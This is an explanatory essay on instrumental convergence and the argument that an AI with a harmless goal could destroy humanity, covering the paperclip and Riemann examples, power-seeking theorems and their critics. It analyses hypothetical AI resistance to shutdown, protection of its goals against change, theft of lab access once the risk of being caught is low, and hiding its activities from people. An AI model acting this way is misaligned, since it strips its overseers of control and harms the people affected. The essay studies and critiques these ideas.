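# How an AI with a harmless goal could destroy humanity as a side effect

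## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

One of the oldest arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a machine could wipe out humanity while pursuing a harmless goal, such as making paperclips or proving a theorem. A sufficiently capable system would look for the most effective means to its goal, which might include taking the land, energy and raw materials that people live on, or preventing people from switching it off. If nothing in the goal gave the system a reason to hold back, and nobody could stop it, people would die as a side effect. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes the argument: "The issue is not malice, but indifference." The two researchers think AI is likely to wipe out humanity this way if developers race ahead.

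Most writers on the subject have in mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, so the case for the claim consists largely of reasoning from four premises.

1. Goal-pursuit: a capable AI system pursues a goal, and picks the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Indifference: the goal gives people's welfare no weight, or too little.
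3. Conflict: the best means to the goal compete with what people need to live.
4. Loss of control: nobody can stop the system.

If all four premises hold, people lose things they need and cannot get them back. Whether everyone dies depends on how much the system takes, so the argument leads to extinction rather than hardship only if "compete" means taking so much that nobody can survive. The argument also fails if any premise is false. For example, an industrial robot has a task and no concern for people, and its arm can hit a worker who is in its way, but it doesn't threaten humanity because someone can cut the power.

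The premises are conditions, and a person can accept that they could all hold together without predicting that they will. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a wiki about making advanced AI safe, argues that most possible goals would lead a powerful system to gather resources by default. It also says that designers might deliberately build a system that does not, and that the argument alone is not enough to estimate how likely they are to try or succeed.

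### Goals, utility functions and side effects

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. In an example from Arbital, airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. An AI could likewise gather resources or protect itself without feeling greed or fear. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals.

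To reason about such systems, theorists borrow the utility function from economics. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to, it weighs each number by a probability. For every available action *a* it adds up, over the possible outcomes *o*,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

and takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility.

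Real software need not contain an explicit utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect advanced systems to behave as if they had one. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. A system able to improve itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and an agent without them acts as if it maximised some utility function. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect anyone to exploit them, and that repairing them takes resources. The premise that AI systems will pursue goals can still hold, since it requires only that a system steer fairly consistently towards some outcome.

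A side effect is a change that the system causes but that isn't part of its goal. Suppose *U* counts only paperclips. One plan makes a million paperclips and leaves a nearby town unharmed. Another makes a million and one but poisons the town's water. The agent chooses the second plan because it makes one more paperclip and harm to the town doesn't affect *U*.

Giving the AI a little concern for people does not fix this, which is why the premise of indifference includes the words "or too little". Suppose the function subtracts a thousand paperclips for every death. A plan that kills eight billion people still scores higher than one that kills nobody if it yields more than eight trillion extra paperclips. At a gram each, those paperclips would take eight million tonnes of wire, which is a small amount for an industry that covers a planet.

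Harm can be a means to a goal, a side effect of pursuing it, or the goal itself. Airport staff who shoot geese beside the runway kill them as a means of protecting planes, which geese can bring down. The builders who drained a marsh to lay the runway also killed birds, but they accepted those deaths as a side effect that did nothing for the airport. Someone who shoots geese out of hatred wants the harm for its own sake.

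The argument about AI covers the other two cases but not hatred. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". A machine that killed people to keep them from switching it off would be using their deaths as a means, while one that covered all the farmland with solar panels would be accepting their deaths as a consequence. Both are side effects under the definition above because killing people is not part of the final goal, although in everyday speech only the farmland case would be called a side effect. The difference could matter to survivors, because a machine that treats people as a threat has a reason to pursue them onto land it has no use for, while one that just needs farmland has no particular reason to do so.

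### What "well-intentioned" can mean

People sometimes call the AI in this story well-intentioned, which may mean any of three things. Its goal may be harmless in itself, such as making paperclips, playing chess or calculating the digits of pi. Someone may have chosen its goal in order to help people, for example by curing a disease. Or the AI may care about people, meaning that their welfare, in the full sense that they understand it, is one of its final goals and has great weight.

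A goal with harmless content can still lead to disaster, as the poisoned town shows. Goals meant to help are not much safer, because the system pursues the goal its designers specified, which may differ from what they wanted. A machine that aims to reduce the number of cancer patients to zero could succeed by killing everyone. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* has a similar example, in which designers use smiles as a measure of happiness and the AI reshapes every human face into a smile, or fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) worried about a milder outcome, in which a superintelligence brings about a state of affairs people now think desirable, but something essential to human flourishing is permanently lost.

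The argument assumes an AI that is indifferent to people, so it does not apply to one that really cares about them. Bostrom expected a caring system to protect its own kindness, reasoning that a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. Such a system might still do damage by miscalculation, but greater intelligence should make that rarer, while it makes an indifferent system more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI smarter than humans could care deeply about people, but they doubt that developers using current methods can choose what their systems will end up caring about.

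Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be benevolent. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom added that it does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. It also cannot establish how likely an indifferent superintelligence is, because that depends on how people build and train these systems.

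### Origins

In the Riemann hypothesis thought experiment, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to help with the proof, killing everyone in the process. Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, but there is little evidence for this. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea is "possibly" his.

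Minsky did publish a more general warning in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984). Minsky looked forward to programs that would take a statement of what their users want and work out the rest, but warned that leaving the choice of means to a servant is always dangerous. The wider the choice, Minsky wrote, the greater the danger that people will discover too late that the servant misread their goals. The epilogue mentions the Sorcerer's Apprentice and a Jack Williamson story in which robots set out to protect people from themselves, but it does not mention the Riemann hypothesis.

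In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the Riemann scenario one of the failures that people asked about most often, and distinguished two ways it could happen. In the first, the AI wants to serve people and tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis because someone asked it to. Destroying the solar system would then be a mistake by the AI's own standards, and Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do it would be intelligent enough to notice the mistake. In the second, proving the hypothesis is itself the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one, so the destruction would not conflict with any wider purpose.

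Bostrom introduced the paperclip example two years later and used it to make two points. The first is that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second, made later in the paper, is that a disaster could happen by accident. A "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The programmers' good intentions don't prevent this, because the machine does not share them. The paper still ends by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help avert other catastrophes.

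Omohundro turned the examples into a general argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in a conference volume in 2008) rejects in its abstract the natural assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. In a lecture on the same material, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, all for the sake of chess. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge, and we don't say that people have a drive to file tax returns even though most of them do it.

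The best-known sentence in this literature also dates from 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom's 2012 paper then stated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses together, using the example of an AI that calculates digits of pi. The AI might cooperate with people as long as this produced more digits, but its behaviour would change as soon as it expected more digits from a world without humans. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider public. All of this was argument by example and analogy, as people sympathetic to it recognised. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the case intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and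 set out to supply some mathematics.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Claude did not turn the planet into computers, as the AI does in the thought experiment about proving the hypothesis.

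The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes a crude reading of the thought experiment, on which any AI strong enough to solve the problem would consume the world in solving it. It does not refute the careful reading, which concerns an unstoppable system that values nothing except the theorem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Whatever final goals Claude has, if it has any, it took up the proof as a task under a person's direction.

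The proof weakens the example itself. The example assumed the problem was so hard that a solar system's worth of computers would be worth having, but a mathematician and a model solved it with the computers people already had. The best way to achieve this goal turned out not to take anything people need. Calculating the digits of pi is a safer example because they never run out. The proof also shows that an AI can help do what no mathematician had managed in 167 years without escaping human control. Loss of control therefore does not follow from brilliance at mathematics, and that premise needs separate support.

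Lean verifies that each step of the proof is valid, not how a system behaved while finding it, so the successful check is not evidence about side effects. People also understand little of the proof itself. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages. Watching what AI systems do while pursuing their goals would provide better evidence about side effects. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that, if well-meaning AIs were prone to blunders of the Riemann kind, many smaller ones would appear in the laboratory first.

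## Why would unrelated goals call for the same means?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that goals with nothing else in common still lead to many of the same means. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such goals to drivers who are heading to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Without this overlap, the premise of conflict would be hard to defend. A paperclip machine might compete with people for steel and a medical machine for something else, but nobody could say in advance that a machine with an unknown goal would be dangerous.

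The lists of shared means differ a little. Omohundro included improving oneself, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He also said that a system would guard whatever it uses to measure its success, so that the readings stay accurate. Bostrom's list is similar but adds better technology. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on freedom from interference, both by people and by rival AIs.

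### A machine told to cure a disease

Suppose a company gives a capable AI system a single goal, to find a drug that cures a certain disease within ten years. Its utility function is 1 if it finds a cure in time and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is just the probability of a cure. It has a long list of compounds to try, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If the system can test *n* of them, the chance that at least one works is

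$$P(\text{cure}) = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This comes to about 10% for a hundred tests, 63% for a thousand, 99.3% for five thousand and 99.995% for ten thousand.

Money raises *n* because it pays for compounds, staff and clinical trials. Laboratory access also raises *n*, and may matter more than money if every suitable laboratory is busy. Computing power can raise the chance that each test succeeds, because the system can simulate compounds and test the likelier ones first. If that doubles the chance per test, a thousand tests give an 86% chance of a cure instead of 63%.

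Nothing in the formula is specific to medicine. It would work equally well for a machine that searches for oil or a sunken ship, and that machine would also do better with more money, equipment and computing power.

Each extra test raises the chance of a cure, though by less than the one before. Going from five thousand tests to ten thousand adds about 0.7 percentage points. A human director would probably stop at five thousand and spend the rest of the budget on another disease. The system's only goal is to cure this one, so it would pursue the extra 0.7 points unless doing so somehow made a cure less likely.

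*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a grimmer version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because testing drugs on everybody at once is the fastest way to find a cure. In terms of the formula, it has turned the human population into a resource for testing drugs.

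### When each means helps and when it doesn't

The argument is simplest for resources. Omohundro pointed out that all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy. Arbital applies this to a machine whose only goal is to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. A brick could hold the button down, but the machine could make the button safer by building a fortress around it and storing energy for repairs. The argument assumes that the system can always achieve its goal a little more fully or with a little more certainty, and that gathering resources is worth the time it takes. A draft of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, has a counterexample. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

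A more intelligent system would also find the cure sooner, which gives the disease machine a reason to rewrite its own software. To recognize this reason, it has to understand that it is a program and that better code or hardware would let it get more done. In 2016 Arbital judged that kind of reasoning to be well beyond the AI of the time, but any current chatbot can explain it. The machine must also be able to tell whether the improved version will still try to cure the disease. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to design better versions of itself only as far as it can keep them faithful to its own preferences. A system that could not check this would face the same problem as its human developers, and might do better not to modify itself.

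Keeping one's goal unchanged is the most disputed of these means. If somebody changed the disease machine's goal to composing music, it would stop looking for a cure, which is a loss by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to prevent this. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right for people, since we don't call someone irrational for losing interest in collecting stamps. The argument is weaker for a machine that maximises expected utility. Before the change, such a machine rates both futures by its current goal, and the future in which it keeps looking for a cure scores higher.

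Even a machine of that kind can have reason to let its goal change. Gallow imagines one with two buttons, whose only goal is to press the left button as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its only goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. The machine therefore has to let its goal change in order to press the left button even once.

A machine with the goal of finding a cure has a reason to keep running, because it can't find one while it is off. This assumes that nobody else will do the job equally well. If the company wanted to replace the machine with a better one that had the same goal, the old machine would make a cure more likely by allowing the replacement.

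A plan is more reliable when no one can interfere with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would prefer plans that leave few important decisions to other agents, and would want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that it would have to share resources with. This assumes that people are more likely to get in the way than to help. The disease machine would need doctors, suppliers and patients until it had machines to replace them, and driving them off before then would end its trials. If it had misread some of its data, a doctor who overruled it would make a cure more likely.

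A system would drop any of these means once it stopped serving the goal. Arbital compares them with a chess program's pawns. The program will sacrifice a pawn to reach checkmate, though someone who had only seen it defend its pawns might think it had a drive to protect them. The disease machine would likewise give up its computers, or its existence, if that were the surest way to a cure.

### Useful, worth pursuing, and pursued

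Some means would make a wide range of goals more achievable in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom concludes from this that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad and Gallow both object that the conclusion does not follow. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but won't try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. Gallow adds that anything, even birthday candles, is useful if getting it requires no sacrifice.

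Arbital, which defends the thesis, accepts the point. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but it is a poor plan if somebody else sells the same ticket for $400. To show that a means is worth pursuing, one has to compare it with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing. Arbital then makes this comparison for a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that nobody opposes. It could make some paperclips by trading with people and respecting their property. But if it could make 10<sup>55</sup> by expanding as fast as possible and ignoring the law, and could not make as many by trading, it would not trade.

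The disease machine shows why the words "that nobody opposes" matter. Suppose it can honestly test five thousand compounds, which gives a 99.3% chance of a cure. It could test ten thousand by breaking into other laboratories' systems, but there is a 2% risk that the company finds out and ends the project. The break-in then gives a 98% chance of a cure, so honesty is the better plan. If the machine becomes skilled enough to reduce the risk to 0.1%, the break-in gives a 99.9% chance and becomes the better plan. The machine's goal is the same in both cases, and the extra laboratories are useful in both. Whether they are worth stealing depends on how likely the company is to catch the machine.

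Gallow is wary of the idea that a superintelligence would find such costs low. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires, and the thesis is supposed to hold without such assumptions. This objection is weak for delay and the risk of failure, because they count against almost any plan for almost any goal and a more capable system can reduce them. It is stronger if the system cares that the theft hurts somebody, because that cost doesn't shrink as the system becomes more intelligent.

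Thorstad says that money would serve many personal goals, but that regard for other people, fairness and the law would rule out robbing a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI will cause human extinction therefore has to show more than that AI systems will seek power. It has to show that they will seek so much power, and do so much harm to others in getting it, that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

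The comparison with people is reassuring only if AI systems have scruples about as strong as ours, and the premise of indifference is that they don't. Thorstad doubts that premise, partly because language models understand what people mean. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, proposed sensible research when asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked if it would give everyone tumours, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This answer is good evidence that the model understood the request, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real laboratories and a real deadline, because a system can know what people want without giving it much weight.

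Even a system that cares a lot about its goal might reject some of the best ways to achieve it. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI rejects certain actions as such, and much less on whether it wants the right long-term outcomes. Such a disease machine could calculate that a break-in would make a cure more likely and still refuse to break in, much as Thorstad refuses to rob the bank. Carlsmith admits that a system with long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't forbid, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such scruples in AIs smarter than people. The argument from shared means applies with full force only to a system that chooses its actions entirely by their results.

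### Drawing goals at random

Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range" of goals, and others say "most" goals, which raises the question of how to count them. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose utility function nobody knows, and treats the numbers it gives to outcomes as random. If Sia has to choose among *N* actions, she has a tendency toward one of them when her chance of picking it is greater than 1/*N*. This is a low threshold, since with ten options an action that she picks 11% of the time would meet it.

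One of the three tendencies Gallow finds is that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she values three outcomes at 2, 4 and 9, and can either pick one or press a button that picks one at random. The button is worth 5 to her, the average of the three. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so no set of desires makes the button better than every other choice. Another tendency is that Sia leans towards keeping her desires as they are, which supports Bostrom on the item that Southan, Ward and Semler dispute.

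The remaining tendency is towards actions that give Sia more choices later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where she can choose between two, her favourite of the three will be behind the second door two times out of three. Mathematicians have built theorems about power on this idea. But having more choices is different from having more resources or staying alive, though they may coincide in a particular decision. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or acquiring resources. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce Sia's options by leaving her fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that the three tendencies may give some reason for worry, but that they don't make catastrophe the default outcome that Bostrom claimed it was.

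How much this damages the thesis depends on whether drawing desires at random is the right way to count them. If the value Sia places on each outcome is drawn independently, she may love one world and hate another that differs from it by a grain of sand. Few of her possible desires would look anything like "cure this disease" or "make paperclips". Arbital counts only goals that a computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long can specify, and calls a means convergent if it appears to be part of the best plan for at least 90% of them. Making as many paperclips as possible is a short goal in this sense, and more matter helps with it. But plenty of other short goals may need very little matter, and nobody has counted how many do.

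People make AI systems by training them on tasks, and neither method resembles that. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task, but sets the point aside. Yudkowsky and Soares start from training. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to care about a great many strange things, perhaps millions. If it can never have enough of even one of them, it has a use for every resource within reach. This is a good answer to the milk errand, because a machine that fetches milk and also has one insatiable interest does have a reason to hoard. But the answer depends on a claim about what training produces, which logic alone can't establish. The insatiable interest would also have to outweigh any scruples that came out of the same training.

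### Is the idea clear enough to use?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin considers two accounts of what it takes for an action to promote a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. On the first account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than it would be otherwise, and the account has to specify what "otherwise" means. Buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco makes you more likely to get there than staying at home does, but no more likely than buying a $400 one. On the second, the action has to fit the goal in some suitable way.

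A defender of the thesis can avoid the question by doing without the notion of promotion. An agent that maximises expected utility compares its actions directly with one another, and it ranks them in the same order whatever baseline one uses. But the thesis then covers only agents that choose in roughly this way. It is also harder to apply, because one has to compare whole plans, including their risks, as in the case of the break-in.

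In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2026, Arepo made a broader attack, arguing that people have used the concept too loosely for it to predict anything and that the definition probably can't be repaired. Arepo groups the concept with other sweeping forecasts made before there was evidence, most of which failed. On the most favourable reading, Arepo thinks, it predicts the behaviour of AI systems much less well than a good general model should. Arepo would replace it with something more grounded, and suspects that fear of AI takeover may do harm by supporting warlike and nationalistic feeling.

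Calling the thesis incoherent is too strong. Its mild form is hard to doubt, because money and a general education are useful for many different purposes. Arbital's definition is coherent too, although its 90% threshold is arbitrary and applying it relies on intuition. The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Arbital does not offer the thesis as a forecast, so a well-behaved chatbot can't disprove it, but nobody can derive the odds of an AI takeover from it either.

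Yudkowsky and Soares do make predictions, for instance that a superintelligence would hide its activities until people could no longer stop it. Good behaviour before that point doesn't count against this prediction, since a system that was hiding its activities would also behave well.

A narrower prediction would be easier to test. Researchers could give a system a goal, vary whether extra computing power helps with it, and see whether the system takes the extra power only when it helps. If so, the system is treating computing power as a means. If it takes the power regardless, the tendency must come from somewhere else. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests two possible sources: the character that a model has learned to play, and reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. A model with such a tendency could be very good at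 hacking but very bad at judging whether a hack served any larger plan. It might do serious damage in a bid for power that had no chance of succeeding. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AIs that seek power for good reasons of their own.

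## Can it be proved that most goals favour gaining power?

Several researchers have proved versions of this claim, but only for idealised agents. If someone picks a perfect planner's goal at random, without favouring any outcome, the planner will probably keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Nobody has proved that the systems people train will have goals of that kind. "Power" in these results means the ability to reach many outcomes or achieve many goals, so an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anyone.

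### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to test whether an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

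The model relies on the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it borrows and yields some extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region, and the agent gives every state of that region the same score. If the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because nothing that happens in the region affects the agent's total score, so any plan that leaves the region alone can be improved by taking the extra resources and using them elsewhere.

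The agent caring a little about the region protects it no better than the small penalty for deaths protected people in the paperclip example. Every optimal plan still takes the region's resources if they are worth more to the agent elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

Even an agent that cares a lot about the region where people live may harm them, as an example called the Bit Universe shows. Each region consists of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it for good but releases one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip another bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with 1s in some regions worth more than in others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, while an empty region reads 0000. If a 1 in the empty region is worth one point and a 1 in the people's region is worth nothing, the agent burns all four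 of the people's bits to turn the empty region into 1111. If a 1 in the people's region is worth two points, the agent burns bits in the empty region instead and turns the people's region into 1111. The people lose their pattern either way, because the agent's goal counts only 1s and ignores the pattern they prefer.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans without caring about their welfare. The hard question is how an agent that does care about people would behave, and the model gives no reason to think that designers would give the human region a low weight. Thorstad also suggests telling the agent to ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. An agent with that rule no longer simply maximises its score, so the theorems don't cover it.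 Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept this, since they conclude that people should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them the right goals. The model can't settle whether developers know how to do either.

The model also makes its agent unrealistically strong. The agent knows the results of all its actions, and it exists outside the world it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent somebody damaging it. A region offers a cheap lunch only if taking its resources yields at least as much as it uses up, which it may not if the people who live there can fight back.

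### Options and the off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions would be best for most goals, without assuming that the agent was indifferent to anything. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process, which describes a world with a finite number of states, such as the positions in a board game. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects on each step it spends there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

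An agent's power in a state *s* is how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V\*<sub>R</sub>(s)* is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

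For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that is off stays in one state for ever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, which is 0.5. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward. The higher of two random rewards averages about 0.67, so that is the agent's power. With a choice of three states, its power is 0.75.

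Now give the agent an off switch. It can let someone switch it off, which leads to a single final state, or it can stay on and later settle in any one of *k* other final states. It cares only about where it ends up. Each of the *k* + 1 final states gets an independent random reward from the same distribution, with no ties. Every final state then has the same chance of having the highest reward, so the off state is the best one with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and

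$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This comes to 75% for three other final states, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. The agent stays on because it probably can't reach its favourite outcome while it is off.

The argument also works without random draws. Suppose there are two final states besides off, and the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The off state gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining four. Turner and colleagues generalised this kind of swapping. Suppose one action leads to a set of options, and another leads to a copy of that set with different labels plus some extra options. If a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger set better. Each arrangement of rewards that favours the smaller set can therefore be paired with one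 that favours the larger set. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements, in which the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

"Most" in their theorems thus means only "at least half", leaving out ties. Their shutdown result says that agents tend to avoid being turned off if they give the distant future as much weight as the present, can't leave the off state once in it, and could settle in several other states. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even reward functions that look nothing like the game's usual score.

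Keeping options open can be harmless or even welcome. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because doing so would leave the robot with fewer options. More power is also not always worth having. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which an agent chooses between a position with a power of 0.75 and one with a power of 0.67. The position with less power is the better choice two times out of three, because going to the other is usually a detour.

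"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" predicts that its main conclusions will hold more widely, but its proofs cover only perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The paper presents the claim that agents will gather resources at others' expense as a conjecture. It also cautions that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power.

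### What the counting leaves out

Going from "most arrangements of rewards" to "most AI systems" requires assuming that the arrangements are about equally likely to come up, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose that the rewards in the off-switch example are again random numbers between 0 and 1, but the designers add 0.5 to the reward for being off. With three other final states, the chance that staying on is best falls from 75% to 27%. With nine, it falls from 90% to 40%. If they add 1 instead, off is always best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show that such reward functions are hard to find.

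Thorstad supports this point with the example of someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we shuffled how much that person values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her, most of the results would favour a crime. But it isn't luck that most people would help, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make them more likely to commit one. The example shows that we can't predict how an agent will behave just by counting the values it could have, though it doesn't show that training will shape an AI's values as well as upbringing shapes most people's.

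The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has a hundred states and the outside world has three final states. If all 103 get independent random rewards, the best state is in Dreamland 97% of the time. One could conclude that most agents would go there, but then providing a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or one could answer that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

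The second answer is better. A machine that wants paperclips would rate every dream as worthless, however many there were, because no dream contains a paperclip. It would stay out of Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid shutdown. But this repeats the informal argument about shared means, which depends on what the machine wants rather than on how many states there are.

Thorstad's other main objection, which would stand even if the counting were sound, is that an agent can keep its options open without aiming to disempower humanity. It might do so in order to drink green tea, save the whales or help people. Avoiding shutdown makes an agent that already aims to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't give the agent that aim. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

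### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever a setting such as the reward function leads to an outcome in a smaller set, swapping some of that setting's entries produces one that leads to a larger set. If there are *n* such swaps, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. This strengthens the earlier "at least half". In the off-switch example there are *k* swaps, one for each final state besides off, which again gives *k*/(*k* + 1).

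A decision rule doesn't have to be intelligent to be retargetable. A rule that takes a number from one to six and makes Pac-Man die on a one and survive on anything else is retargetable, while a rule that makes him die on every number isn't. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys and swords. An older learning method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. A method that explores better can find a sword several rooms away, and will get it if the designers make swords worth more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking systems for most reward functions.

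The theorem no longer assumes that the system acts optimally, but it still counts all settings equally. Retargetability also makes a training method useful, because changing the rewards can redirect a system towards accepting shutdown as well as towards staying on. The outcome depends on which settings developers choose and whether the system learns what they intended.

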